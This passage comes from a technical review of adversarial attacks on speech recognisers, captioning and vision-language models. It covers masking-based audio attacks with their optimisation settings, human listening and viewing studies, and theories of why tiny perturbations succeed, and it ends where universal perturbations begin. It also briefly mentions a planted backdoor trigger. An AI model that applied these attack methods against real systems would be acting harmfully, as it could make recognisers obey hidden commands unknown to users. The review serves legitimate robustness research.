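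Qin and colleagues built the threshold into the loss instead. Their target was Lingvo, a recogniser that writes token by token. Let p(k) be the level of the perturbation in frequency band k of one window, and M(k) the masking threshold of the original recording there, both in decibels. A window of 2,048 samples has 1,025 of these narrow bands, and the penalty is

L_mask(x, δ) = (1/1025) Σₖ max{ p(k) − M(k), 0 }

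If the threshold in a band is 52 dB, a perturbation of 40 dB adds nothing to the sum and one of 58 dB adds 6. The penalty is called a hinge because it stays at zero up to the threshold and rises beyond it. The attacker gains nothing by making the perturbation quieter than the threshold. The attacker can therefore put a lot of noise under a loud vowel while keeping the pauses clean.

The full attack minimises

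L(x + δ, y*) + β · L_mask(x, δ)

where β sets the weight of the penalty. Minimising this sum from the start worked poorly, because it is hard to push a large perturbation under the threshold and still produce the target. Qin and colleagues therefore split the search into two stages.

The first stage of the attack ignores masking and searches for a small perturbation that produces the attacker's chosen transcript. The change to any sample is limited to 2,000 at first. The stage runs for 1,000 steps and checks the transcript every ten. Each time the perturbation succeeds, the limit drops by at least a fifth.

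The second stage starts from that perturbation, removes the limit and adds the masking penalty, with β initially at 0.05. Over 4,000 steps, β rises by 20% whenever a check finds the exact target and falls by 20% whenever a less frequent check does not. The perturbation can therefore grow louder where the speech covers it.

In practice they computed the penalty from energies, because the logarithm in the decibel formula could make the gradients unstable. As a result, exceeding a threshold of 52 dB by 6 dB adds about 1,600 times as much to the penalty as exceeding a threshold of 20 dB by the same amount. Because removing faint noise from quiet bands lowers the penalty very little, the search may leave it in, which could explain some of what listeners later heard.

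The attack made Lingvo produce the exact target for all 1,000 recordings. When the recordings were unaltered, Lingvo transcribed only 58.6% of them without an error.

### What listeners heard

Schönherr and colleagues first tested whether people could still understand the altered recordings. In a soundproof room, 22 people at their university, none of them native English speakers, listened through headphones and typed what they understood. Their word error rate was 12.59% on original recordings and 12.61% on altered ones. When they heard only the added noise, nobody recognised any speech in it, so the perturbation did not reveal the hidden command.

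In a second test, another 30 people compared several versions of nine recordings with the originals and rated their quality from 0 to 100. The researchers excluded three of these people. The recordings contained speech, music or birdsong. The versions made without hearing thresholds always received the lowest ratings. Thresholds improved the ratings, but listeners still usually preferred the original. The altered versions often scored above 80, and about as well as the original, for only one recording, which was of birds. Most of these attacks therefore failed the strictest test, although nobody misunderstood the speech.

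Qin and colleagues tested the two stronger claims. They recruited 80 people online and assigned each person to one of three experiments, each with 20 tasks. They asked everyone to wear headphones and allowed them to replay the clips. They excluded three people who failed questions with obvious answers. All the clips came from the digital files, and Carlini and Wagner's attack and the masked attack used the same target phrases.

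| Task and answer counted | Unaltered audio | Masked attack | Carlini and Wagner's attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| One clip: "contains background noise" | 19% | 23% | 66% |
| Original and altered clip: chose the original as more natural | 50% expected by chance | 66% | 82% |
| Two clips: "identical" | 85% | 76% | 24% |

The first row supports the claim that the masked recordings sound normal when people hear each one by itself. The difference between 19% and 23% was not statistically significant, but with roughly 27 people in each experiment, the test could have missed a small effect.

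The second row shows that people could often hear a difference when they had both versions. Listeners chose the original over the masked version 66% of the time. If they guessed whenever they heard no difference, they heard one in about 32% of pairs. The same calculation gives 64% for Carlini and Wagner's attack. When people compared the two attacks directly, they chose the masked version as more natural 83% of the time.

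The gap in the third row is smaller, probably because unsure listeners could answer "identical", whereas the second experiment forced a choice. Listeners correctly judged 85% of identical pairs but heard a difference in the other 15%, so such judgements are unreliable. Practice helped slightly, as people were about 3% better at distinguishing altered from clean clips in the second half of the session.

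The title's "imperceptible" is therefore accurate for a clip that someone hears once, without the original, and too strong for a direct comparison.

### Listening tests from 2025 and 2026

Attackers still use the masking penalty. In *Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable*, Zhang, Mi and colleagues (2026) combine it with an L∞ budget in an untargeted attack on the encoders of current speech models, but they aim only for noise that people will find acceptable. The attack in *Beyond Waveform Robustness* rebuilds the whole recording and penalises unsteady speech features and extra energy above 6,000 Hz instead of using a masking threshold.

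Some papers use computed scores instead of human listeners. *TransferBreaker* adds steady noise at an SNR of 27 dB and reports 0.97 out of 1 on STOI, which estimates intelligibility, and 3.0 on PESQ, a quality score that goes up to about 4.5. It acknowledges that people may faintly hear the noise in pauses. This is because the noise continues when the speaker stops, with no speech to mask it.

*Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?* (2025) provides the best recent result from a direct comparison. Fifteen audio and multimedia researchers with high-quality equipment took an ABX test, in which the listener hears two versions of a clip and decides which one a third clip matches. Over 12 pairs of five-second clips, their average accuracy was not significantly above the 50% expected from guessing. The evidence is preliminary because individual scores varied widely and, according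 to the paper, a less conservative statistical test might find a difference. The attack also targeted programs that remove noise from speech, not speech recognisers.

In *GhostWord* (2026), 20 people listened to 50 recordings, each with one altered word, and tried to identify that word by choosing among three words or "None". They were right 42.4% of the time. The paper calls this only modestly above chance, but random guessing would be right 25% of the time, and over 1,000 responses the difference is much too large to be luck. Listeners still rated the altered word as clear or understandable in 94.7% of responses, so the word stayed understandable more reliably than the change went unnoticed. The comparison with adversarial perturbations is indirect, because the altered sound was a trigger that the attacker had planted during training.

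A listener may also notice a sound without understanding it. *A Systematic Study of Cross-Modal Typographic Attacks on Audio-Visual Reasoning* (2026) measured noticing and understanding separately by adding ordinary speech to videos at different volumes. Sixteen people rated the videos, and Qwen2.5-Omni, a model that processes sound and video, answered questions about such videos.

| Relative volume of added speech | Noticed | Understood every word | Success of the attack on the model |
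|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 18.3% |
| 0.05 | 22.7% | 0% | 21.9% |
| 0.25 | 69.6% | 4.3% | 32.3% |
| 2 | 100% | 82.6% | 54.7% |

Quiet speech that most people missed raised the attack's success rate by only 3.6 percentage points. Nobody had optimised this speech against the model, so the result suggests how much an attacker gains by computing a perturbation instead of talking quietly.

Quality ratings are easier to collect but harder to interpret. *Whispering Under the Eaves* (2025) presents AudioShield, which alters speech to stop recognisers from transcribing it. In an online survey with 49 valid responses, people rated its audio 1.35 to 1.75 points higher than that of three competing methods. AudioShield therefore sounds better than those methods, but people may still hear the change.

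### What the eye misses

The eye also needs a minimum contrast to see light and dark stripes, and that minimum depends on how fine the stripes are. Vision scientists measure fineness in cycles per degree of the visual field, where a cycle is one light stripe and one dark stripe. People are most sensitive to contrast at a few cycles per degree and need much more of it to see finer patterns.

Many adversarial perturbations resemble fine grain, with values that change from one pixel to the next. Suppose an image 256 pixels wide is displayed at a width of 15 cm and viewed from 61 cm, so that it spans about 14 degrees of the visual field. A pattern that alternates at every pixel then has about nine cycles per degree, which is finer than the eye's most sensitive range. Doubling the viewing distance raises this to about 18 and makes the pattern harder to see, while zooming in makes it easier to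 see, but neither changes the norm of the perturbation.

Human vision is also sharp only in about the central five degrees of the visual field, and resolution falls steadily outside it (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018, *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*). A viewer who looks at a dog's face gets little fine detail from the edge of the picture, whereas an image network receives every pixel at full resolution.

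Texture in an image hides noise much as a loud sound hides a quieter one. Grass or fur already contains many small changes in brightness, so a perturbation of similar scale and direction is hard to notice.

In *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019) measured just-noticeable differences, the smallest changes that people detect. They recruited 68 people online and kept the 42 who passed all the attention checks. Each participant looked at a 299-by-299-pixel photograph of a panda, a macaw or a cat and pressed a key to strengthen a change until it became visible. They could also go back to the original. The table gives the median number of brightness steps at which people noticed each change.

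| Picture | Values changed, all by the same number of steps | Noticed at |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 288 red values, scattered | 62 steps |
| Cat | 288 red values, around the eyes | 37 steps |
| Panda | 288 red values, scattered | 57.5 steps |
| Panda | all three colours of 96 scattered pixels (288 values) | 31 steps |
| Panda | a central square of 101 × 101 pixels (30,603 values) | 6 steps |
| Panda | the whole image (268,203 values) | 9.5 steps |

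In the two cat rows, changes of the same number of steps have equal L0, L1, L2 and L∞ norms, but people noticed the change around the eyes much sooner. The norms are also equal in the first two panda rows, but a change to all three colours of a pixel was easier to see than scattered changes to red alone. The last two rows are even harder to explain with a norm. Changing the whole panda picture was less noticeable than changing only a square in the middle, probably because the square had a visible border.

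Sen and colleagues also tested patterns from real attacks on an image classifier. In the macaw image, people noticed the pattern from projected gradient descent at a median L2 norm of about 1,049, an average change of two steps per value. In the panda image, they noticed the pattern from Goodfellow and colleagues' single-update attack at an average change of about four steps per value.

These thresholds give a rough check on the budgets used against captioning models. Chen and colleagues' average change of 0.55 steps, on images of the same size, is well below both thresholds. Li and colleagues' perturbations average 9.2 steps at their largest budget, more than twice the higher threshold, so viewers who could switch between the original and altered images would probably see the change. They might still accept the altered image if they saw it alone, since Sen and colleagues' participants knew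 that a change was coming and watched it grow. Visibility also depends on the pattern of a change as well as its size, so the comparison across attacks is loose.

### Equal norms, different pictures

*On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* (Sharif, Bauer and Reiter, 2018) argues that two images can look alike even if the norm of the difference between them is large, and that a small norm doesn't guarantee that they look alike. For example, shifting or rotating a picture slightly can produce a large norm but leave the picture looking much the same.

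Sharif and colleagues ran three online studies with 399 participants to show that keeping the norm (size) of a change small does not guarantee that people will still recognise the image correctly. One group labelled original images, a second labelled images altered to fool a neural network, and a third labelled images with changes of similar norm, chosen to mislead people as well. When the researchers altered about 4% of the pixels in images of handwritten digits, or about 30 pixels in a 28-by-28 image, people in the third group gave the correct digit only 3% of the time. The researchers note that this does not make published attacks visible, because nothing in an algorithm designed only to fool a network favours changes that also mislead people.

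A change can also be large but believable. In *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (2019), the attacker recolours a photograph or alters its texture without using a norm to limit the size of the change. Nearly 600 people saw pairs of original and altered photographs for three seconds and picked the realistic one. They chose the recoloured version 47.6% of the time and the retextured version 43.3%, where 50% would mean that they could not tell the altered photograph from the original. The attacker wants an image that looks normal, even if comparing it with the original would reveal different colours.

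### Similarity scores in place of viewers

Sen and colleagues surveyed 32 attack papers on image classification, and 27 of them used norms. About half of those 27 justified the choice only by saying that other papers did the same, and a fifth assumed without evidence that norms match human perception.

Papers on captioning attacks also rarely test whether viewers notice the change. They usually report a norm, call the change invisible or cite an image-similarity score. Chen and colleagues, for example, support their claim with norms and sample images. Viewing tests matter more for attacks on hidden models, because these attacks can change each pixel value by up to 8 or 16 steps, which people might notice.

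Similarity scores are only a partial substitute. SSIM, a common one, compares the brightness, contrast and local structure of two images. Sen and colleagues found that SSIM and the distance between the images in a neural network's last hidden layer both fit people's just-noticeable differences poorly. The L3 norm, which sums the cubes of the changes, fit best of the measures they tried, but it still varied considerably. Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues also found, in *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification* (2019), that norms do not track viewers' ratings. They published the ratings so that researchers could test better measures.

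LPIPS, a learned score that compares how a neural network responds to the two images, has done better. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) showed viewers images from seven kinds of attack and found that LPIPS corresponded well to how visible the changes were. However, LPIPS is itself a neural network, and *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) shows that changes people do not notice can reverse which of two images such a metric rates as closer to a third. A good score is therefore weakest as evidence when the attack optimised the image for it, and a small test with human viewers would be more convincing.

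### Perturbations that influence people

People are much harder to mislead than networks, but they are not completely immune. Elsayed and colleagues showed 38 people photographs for 63 or 71 milliseconds each and asked them to choose between two answers, such as cat or dog. Ten high-contrast random patterns followed each image to interrupt further processing. The researchers had computed the perturbations on ten image networks at once, after giving each network a layer that blurs the image away from the centre of gaze, as the eye does.

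The experiment used an L∞ budget of 32 steps, large enough for people to see the perturbation on the screen. The control added the same perturbation upside down. Flipping a perturbation leaves its norms almost unchanged, but the flipped version altered the predictions of two test networks on fewer than 1.5% of images.

People made more mistakes when the perturbation was the right way up. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports what appears to be the same experiment, with matching numbers of participants. The error rate was 4 to 9 percentage points higher than with the control, or 0.66 standard deviations.

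Elsayed and colleagues also included images for which both answers were wrong, such as an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog" in a session about cats and dogs. With a budget of 40 steps, people chose the attacker's class more than half the time in all three pairs of classes tested. Poor image quality alone cannot explain this, since it would not make one wrong answer more likely than the other.

Some of the extra mistakes may still have come from the perturbation covering useful details. When 50 other people had unlimited time to distinguish cats from dogs, they misclassified 13.5% of the adversarial images and 8.9% of the controls.

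Veerabadran and colleagues therefore ran three more experiments with smaller budgets of 2, 4, 8 and 16 steps and no time limit. About 390 people took part in each. They saw two slightly different versions of the same photograph and had to choose one, even if the question made little sense, such as which omelette looked more like a cat.

| The two versions | Question | Preference for the version predicted by the networks, above 50% |
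|---|---|---|
| Altered towards the photograph's own class, and away from it | Which looks more like that class? | 3 to 5 points |
| Altered towards another class, and altered with the mirror image of that perturbation | Which looks more like the other class? | 5 to 7 points |
| Altered towards one wrong class, and towards another | Which looks more like each class in turn? | 5 to 7 points |

The ranges are 95% confidence intervals across all four budgets. The last experiment is the most convincing, because people's choices depended on the question. Someone who always picked the clearer or less distorted picture would have given the same answer to both questions.

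The effect grew with the budget but was reliable even at two steps. At that level in the last experiment, people chose the predicted version 52% of the time, two points above chance, compared with 85.3% for a network that the researchers had not used to compute the perturbations. The perturbation can influence a choice between two nearly identical pictures, but people made few errors when classifying a single altered image, even at 16 steps.

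Earlier studies disagreed about how similarly people and networks respond to adversarial images. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2019) found that people could often guess which label a network had given an adversarial image. Many of the images were synthetic patterns or visibly altered, so participants may have worked out the label from what they could plainly see. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020) attributed much of the agreement to educated guesses from colour and other superficial features. Agreement fell almost to chance in experiments that controlled for the choice of images and answers. Veerabadran and colleagues' results are harder to explain this way because both pictures in a pair had the same obvious content.

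It is uncertain why people resist adversarial perturbations so much better than networks do. Elsayed and colleagues suggest that feedback within the brain may help. The networks they used process an image in a single forward pass, whereas the visual cortex has many more feedback connections than forward ones, and people move their eyes around a scene. With a longer look, people would have time to use these processes to correct a first impression. Elsayed and colleagues also suggest that people may be vulnerable too, but to different perturbations from those computed on networks without feedback.

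## Why so small a change is enough

A perturbation with 1% of a recording's norm can make a speech recogniser write a different sentence, and changing pixel values by a single brightness step can make a captioning model write a different caption. Researchers have proposed several explanations, but most of the evidence comes from image classifiers, so each explanation still needs to be tested on captioning and speech recognition.

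### Many tiny pushes in one direction

Goodfellow and colleagues start with a linear model, which multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. A perturbation δ changes this score by

w · δ = w₁δ₁ + w₂δ₂ + … + wₙδₙ

If no value may change by more than ε, each term is at most ε|wᵢ|. The attacker reaches this limit everywhere by raising the values with positive weights and lowering those with negative weights, which moves the score by

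ε (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

If a coin toss instead decides the sign of each change, the effects mostly cancel, and the score typically moves by only ε √(w₁² + … + wₙ²). If all n weights have the same size m, the aligned pattern moves the score by εmn and the random one by about εm√n, so the aligned pattern has √n times the effect.

The images that Chen and colleagues attacked each have 268,203 values, so √n is about 518. Under these assumptions, changing every value by one brightness step in the right direction has the same effect as a typical random pattern that changes every value by 518 steps, which is more than the 255 steps available. Unequal weights reduce this advantage, to about 413 if they follow a normal distribution and to 10 if only 100 equal weights differ from zero.

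When the pixels change only slightly, a captioning model's scores change almost linearly with them, even though the model as a whole is nonlinear. The gradient therefore gives each pixel's approximate effect on a score, as the weights do in a linear model. For example, the attacker can take the gradient of the difference between the logits of "bear" and "sign" and move every pixel slightly in the direction that favours "bear".

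Goodfellow and colleagues' main evidence is that one such step often works. For a linear classifier, a single step gives the most damaging perturbation possible within the budget. They trained one to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and the step raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99% when each pixel could change by a quarter of the brightness range. With the same budget, a neural network trained to recognise all ten digits had an error rate of 89.4%. Training that network on randomly perturbed digits barely helped, because random noise almost never points in the damaging direction. After training with two kinds of noise, its error rates under attack were 86.2% and 90.4%.

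Larger images are not necessarily easier to attack, since the original picture's contribution to the score can also grow with the number of pixels. The weakness may also be avoidable. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that a deep network with enough units can represent a function that resists small changes, but ordinary training does not require it to learn one.

### Where a single step stops working

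Carlini and Wagner tested the linear explanation on DeepSpeech. They plotted the CTC loss for a chosen phrase along two directions from the original recording. One led to an adversarial recording they had already made that produced the phrase, and the other followed the sign of the gradient at the original recording.

Close to the original, the loss fell faster in the gradient's direction, but it soon flattened and never fell far enough for the phrase to appear. Moving in the other direction eventually produced the phrase. A single gradient step could still make a transcript wrong, although a longer search did so with less distortion.

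Carlini and Wagner attribute the flattening to computing the mel-frequency cepstrum and to the many steps of DeepSpeech's recurrent network. They conclude that linearity does not hold for audio, which is too broad a conclusion from one plotted example. The plot shows that a linear approximation made at the original recording fails before reaching the target, but an iterative attack computes a new approximation at each step. Thousands of small, aligned changes can still add up, even though the best direction shifts between steps.

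The same limit appears in image captioning as well as in speech recognition. Schlarmann and Hein could spoil OpenFlamingo's captions in ten steps, but could not make it produce a chosen sentence in that many. As the image moves further from the original, a direction of change that made one word of the target more likely may stop doing so, or may make another word less likely.

### Random noise and adversarial noise

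Olivier and Raj compare random and aligned changes in speech more directly. They added white noise as loud as the speech (an SNR of 0 dB) and separately ran an untargeted attack at 40 dB. The table gives the word error rates on 75 LibriSpeech recordings.

| Recogniser | Unaltered | White noise, 0 dB | Adversarial noise, 40 dB |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpeechBrain Transformer | 2.4% | 89.1% | 63.2% |
| Whisper base, multilingual | 3.4% | 77.9% | 80.4% |
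| Whisper small, multilingual | 2.0% | 52.0% | 61.5% |
| Whisper medium, multilingual | 1.5% | 36.5% | 38.9% |
| Whisper large | 1.6% | 32.6% | 34.1% |

On the large model, adversarial noise did about as much damage as white noise with 100 times its norm. For a linear score and a five-second clip of 80,000 samples, the calculation above would give a ratio of about 283. The measured ratio is of a plausible size, but the comparison is loose because word error rate is not a linear score, and white noise at 0 dB does some of its damage by drowning out much of the speech, which removes information.

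The SpeechBrain model, trained only on LibriSpeech, is similar in size to Whisper small. Whisper handled white noise much better, but adversarial noise affected the two models almost equally. Training on a large and varied dataset evidently made Whisper more robust to noise on average, but it did not protect the model from the particular noise an attacker computes.

In *Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable*, Zhang and colleagues shifted an adversarial perturbation in time, which keeps its energy and most of its character but breaks its match with the speech. On HuBERT, a speech model trained on unlabelled audio, the original perturbation gave a word error rate of 193%, compared with 14% for the shifted copy and 10% for random noise of equal energy. The damage therefore depends on how the perturbation lines up with the speech at each moment, and can't be explained by loudness or an unusual sound.

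### Real patterns that people overlook

The linear argument explains how small changes accumulate, but not why a network gives weight to patterns that people do not see. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) trace this to the training data. They argue that images contain "non-robust features", patterns that help predict the correct label but that a small perturbation can reverse. Training a network only for accuracy does not discourage it from using them.

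Their best-known experiment used labels that look wrong to people. The researchers perturbed a photograph of a dog, for example, until a classifier output "cat", and then labeled it "cat". They did this for a whole training set, choosing the new labels at random, and trained a new network on the result. The new network learned to classify unaltered photographs. It must have learned about cats from the perturbations, so these contain patterns that also occur in real pictures of cats. In a companion experiment, the researchers built a training set that kept only the patterns that survive small perturbations. Ordinary training on that set produced a network with some resistance to attack.

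*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions how useful these patterns are. It argues that if they were as useful as ordinary image features, a network trained on them alone should learn good general representations, not just how to predict the labels of one classification task. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) objects that the theory leaves out perturbations that use no predictive pattern, which it calls "adversarial bugs" and describes as blind spots of one particular set of weights.

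All of this work concerns image classification. A corresponding test for speech would alter recordings so that a recogniser transcribes them as randomly chosen phrases, then train a new recogniser on those recordings and phrases. If the new recogniser could transcribe ordinary speech, the perturbations would contain real features of the words, even though no listener in Schönherr and colleagues' study recognised speech in the added noise alone.

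### Features that share directions

Another explanation concerns how a network stores what it has detected. Suppose a layer outputs 1,000 numbers, which can be treated as a point in a 1,000-dimensional space. The network may represent each feature, such as "contains fur", as a direction in that space. At most 1,000 directions can be perpendicular to one another, so if the network represents more features than that, some of their directions must overlap, which researchers call superposition.

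If the features have activations aᵢ and directions vᵢ of length 1, reading off feature j gives

aⱼ + Σᵢ≠ⱼ aᵢ (vᵢ · vⱼ)

The sum is interference from the other features, and it is usually small because most features are inactive on any given input. Suppose feature j overlaps with 200 others by 0.05 each. An ordinary picture that fully activates two of them adds 0.1 to the reading of feature j. A perturbation that activates all 200 at a tenth of full strength adds 1, as much as feature j itself would add if it were fully active.

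Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) tested this exactly in small networks in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*. Each input contained evidence for several classes, and the correct answer was the class with the most evidence, so the researchers could check that a perturbation had fooled the network without changing the correct answer. They passed the information through a layer with fewer dimensions than classes, calculated the best perturbation from the overlaps, and compared it with the one that an ordinary gradient attack found. The two were nearly parallel, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97. When the layer had as many dimensions as classes, the overlaps disappeared and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded.

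The evidence from image networks is weaker. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers on small photographs in ten classes and varied the width of the layer before the output. The overlap between class directions closely predicted how an attack affected the other classes when that layer had two dimensions (a correlation of 0.89), but only weakly when it had ten (0.16). Yet the networks' resistance to attack was low at every width, according to the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026). Overlap in the last layer therefore cannot be the main reason the wider networks were vulnerable, though overlap in earlier layers might be.

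In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) make the stronger claim that superposition may be the primary cause of adversarial examples. In their small networks, which compressed 100 features into 20 dimensions, vulnerability closely tracked the number of features per dimension. Training on adversarial inputs reduced both.

Gorton and Lewis could not measure superposition directly in ResNet18, a standard image classifier, so they used sparse autoencoders, which try to reconstruct a layer's output from a small number of components. The reconstruction was more accurate for networks trained to resist attacks, which they take as a sign of less superposition. Shi and colleagues point out that other differences between the networks could also affect reconstruction accuracy. They also cite Bereska and colleagues (2025), who estimated the number of features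 in a different way and found that it can increase as a network becomes more robust. Neither Gorton and Lewis nor Shi and colleagues directly changed the amount of superposition in a full-sized network to see whether its vulnerability changed.

When a language model has more tokens than its final vector has dimensions, the tokens' directions must overlap. The open model Llama 3 8B, for example, computes the logits of more than 128,000 tokens from a vector of 4,096 numbers. DeepSpeech chooses among only 28 symbols, few enough for each to have its own direction in the last layer, but Carlini and Wagner could still make it write any phrase they tried. A targeted attack therefore does not require overlapping directions at the output, although DeepSpeech's earlier layers may contain many overlapping features.

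### Growth through the layers of a speech encoder

A small change in the waveform can become a large one inside the network. Zhang and colleagues measured this by comparing HuBERT's internal representations of original and altered speech using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. The similarity fell from 0.881 at the input embedding to 0.079 at the last layer.

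They also followed the change through S3Tokenizer, which turns speech into a sequence of discrete codes. The percentages are the norm of the change relative to that of the original signal or representation.

| Stage | Relative change | Growth since the waveform |
|---|---|---|
| Waveform | 15.4% | 1× |
| Spectrogram | 77.1% | 5.01× |
| Encoder output | 152% | 9.87× |

By the end, 99.7% of the codes were different. The largest increase came from the spectrogram, a fixed calculation with no learned weights, while the encoder only about doubled the relative change. Zhang and colleagues give no figures for random noise at these stages, so part of the growth may not be specific to adversarial perturbations.

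The attack's loss also directly penalised similarity between the original and altered representations in HuBERT, Whisper and S3Tokenizer, so a large final difference is not independent evidence of why other attacks work. The perturbation was audible too, with an SNR of about 16 dB. Whisper's representations changed much less, with a final similarity of 0.854, but its word error rate still exceeded 100%. Evidently, similarity averaged over the whole representation can stay high despite changes that greatly affect the decoder's output.

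Gorton and Lewis compared attacks on ResNet18, and their results help explain the limits of a single step. A one-step attack increased the number of active components by 28% in the first layer but by only 2% in the last. An iterative attack increased it by 12% in the first layer and 180% in the last. The iterative attack recomputes the gradient, so it can account for how earlier changes affect later layers, whereas a single step relies on an approximation that becomes less accurate with depth.

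Zhang and colleagues also tested whether different speech encoders are sensitive to the same changes. They combined the gradients from several encoders and extracted the direction these gradients had most in common, using singular value decomposition, a standard way to find the main pattern in a set of vectors. On 30 recordings, HuBERT's word error rate was 155% with a perturbation restricted to that direction, 192% with the full attack, and 26% with the part left after removing that direction.

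This sharing differs from superposition because several models respond to the same change, rather than several features sharing one model. This shared response suggests that much of the sensitivity is not an accident of a single network's weights. However, HuBERT was one of the encoders used to compute the perturbation, so the result on HuBERT does not show how strongly the common direction affects a model that wasn't used to compute it.

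### How much text an input can dictate

An image or a recording contains far more numbers than the text a model writes about it. Fort (2025) suggests in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations and Tokens* that this mismatch is a key reason attacks succeed, and measures it on language models.

A language model converts each token of its prompt into a vector. Fort added a perturbation to the first few vectors and optimised it for 300 steps to make the model continue with a chosen sequence of random tokens. In Pythia-1.4B, an open model with 1.4 billion parameters, perturbing one vector of 2,048 numbers was enough to control about 119 tokens. At that length, about half the tokens came out as intended, so an exact match would require a shorter target. The length grew in proportion to the number of vectors perturbed.

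Fort converts these results into bits. If a vector has d numbers of p bits each, the vocabulary has V tokens, and one vector controls κ tokens (κ here is Fort's symbol, not the margin), the number of input bits needed per output bit is

χ = d p / (κ log₂ V)

For Pythia-1.4B, the vector has 2,048 × 16 = 32,768 bits, and 119 tokens from a vocabulary of about 50,000 take about 1,860 bits, so the ratio χ is about 18. *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations* (2023), an earlier version of the paper, describes the ratio in its abstract as remarkably constant, at about 16 to 25. The later paper's full results range from 15 for one Pythia model to 49 for Phi-1, a Microsoft model.

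By this measure, an image gives an attacker far more options than a short caption requires, even with the smallest possible perturbation budget. A picture 336 pixels square has 338,688 values. If each can rise by one step, fall by one step or stay the same, the attacker controls about 537,000 bits. Specifying ten tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 takes about 156 bits, so there are more than 3,000 input bits for every output bit.

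The calculation shows only that a suitable perturbation could exist. Fort did not limit the size of the perturbation and describes the results as upper bounds. An attacker who alters an image given to a vision-language model cannot set the language model's input vectors freely, because the encoder must produce them from an image close to the original. The calculation also does not predict when a search will fail, as Roh and colleagues' attack on Qwen2-Audio did at 32 words.

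### Help from the decoder's language habits

A decoder that writes one token at a time may make the attacker's target easier to reach, because the first words of the target can make the later ones more likely. Suppose a target has ten words from a vocabulary of 10,000. If every word starts out with a probability of 1 in 10,000, the whole sentence has a probability of 1 in 10^40 (about 133 bits). If only the first word is that unlikely and each later word has a probability of 1 in 4 given the words before it, the sentence has a probability of about 1 in 2.6 billion (31 bits), so the perturbation has to raise it by much less.

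Olivier and Raj had difficulty with the first token of their target on Whisper, which fits this idea. Zhang and colleagues' untargeted attack also shows a decoder supplying fluent text when the audio no longer guides it properly. Given a sentence about a woman roaming around a park, Whisper ended its transcript with "have fun watching people?" written three times.

Other results suggest that learned language patterns are not the main reason attacks work. Fort's targets were random tokens, where earlier tokens do little to predict later ones, and DeepSpeech has no decoder of this kind. Token-by-token recognisers also needed louder perturbations than their CTC counterparts, and on Show-and-Tell the later words of a target failed more often than the earlier ones. The decoder's learned patterns probably make natural sentences easier to produce than random ones, but they can also make some targets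 harder to produce, as they did with passive captions.

### Which explanations compete

Several of these explanations describe different parts of the same process and can all be true. The linear argument explains how small changes add up, and superposition may explain why a network is sensitive to those particular changes. Stevinson and colleagues' formula for the best perturbation makes the connection explicit. If E is the matrix that maps the input to the hidden layer, and w_target and w_source are the directions of the wanted and original classes, then

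δ ∝ Eᵀ (w_target − w_source)

This is the linear argument with an L2 budget, where the overlaps between directions determine how much to change each input value. The effect can be larger when the perturbation grows through the layers, when there are many inputs, or when the decoder is favorable.

Researchers disagree about where the sensitivity comes from. Ilyas and colleagues attribute it to the data, Gorton and Lewis to the way networks compress features, and *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* attributes it partly to flaws in individual networks. The experiment with apparently wrong labels does not settle this. Gorton and Lewis argue that a perturbation made of interfering features would also contain useful information about the target class, so a new network could learn from it too.

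The accounts overlap even here. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that some fragile patterns are entangled with the robust features people recognise, while others are independent artefacts of the dataset. Stevinson and colleagues suggest that the same feature can be robust or fragile depending on how the network represents it.

The accounts differ most clearly in their predictions for a network with enough room to represent each feature separately. If compression is the main cause, giving every feature its own direction should remove most of the vulnerability, as it did in Stevinson and colleagues' synthetic task. If the data contain fragile but useful patterns, a larger network would still learn them and remain vulnerable. Widening only the last layer of an image classifier did little to reduce its vulnerability. A decisive test would have to separate the features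 in every layer, which researchers cannot yet do reliably in a full-sized captioning model or speech recogniser.

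## One perturbation for many inputs

Carlini and Wagner's attack can't start until the recording is complete, and it then takes minutes or more of computing for each recording. It therefore can't be used against live speech, and attacking thousands of uploads takes a lot of computing. With a universal perturbation, the attacker computes δ once and adds it to inputs they have never seen.

### From one input to an average

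An attack on a single input lowers the loss L(x + δ, y*). For a universal perturbation, the attacker collects J inputs and lowers their average loss:

minimise (1/J) Σⱼ L(xⱼ + δ, y*) subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

The gradient of this average is the average of the separate gradients. Suppose each gradient has one part shared by all the inputs and another specific to its own input. If the input-specific parts point in unrelated directions, averaging over 100 inputs leaves the shared part unchanged and shrinks the input-specific part to about a tenth of its usual size, so the shared part has more influence on the perturbation.

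An attack on one recording can strengthen a sound that already resembles a letter of the target, at the moment when the sound occurs. A universal perturbation has to work whatever sounds are present, so it must itself contain the features that lead the model to produce the target output. Ordinary perturbations often depend on the recording they are added to. Zhang and colleagues' attack on HuBERT, for example, lost most of its effect when they shifted the noise in time.

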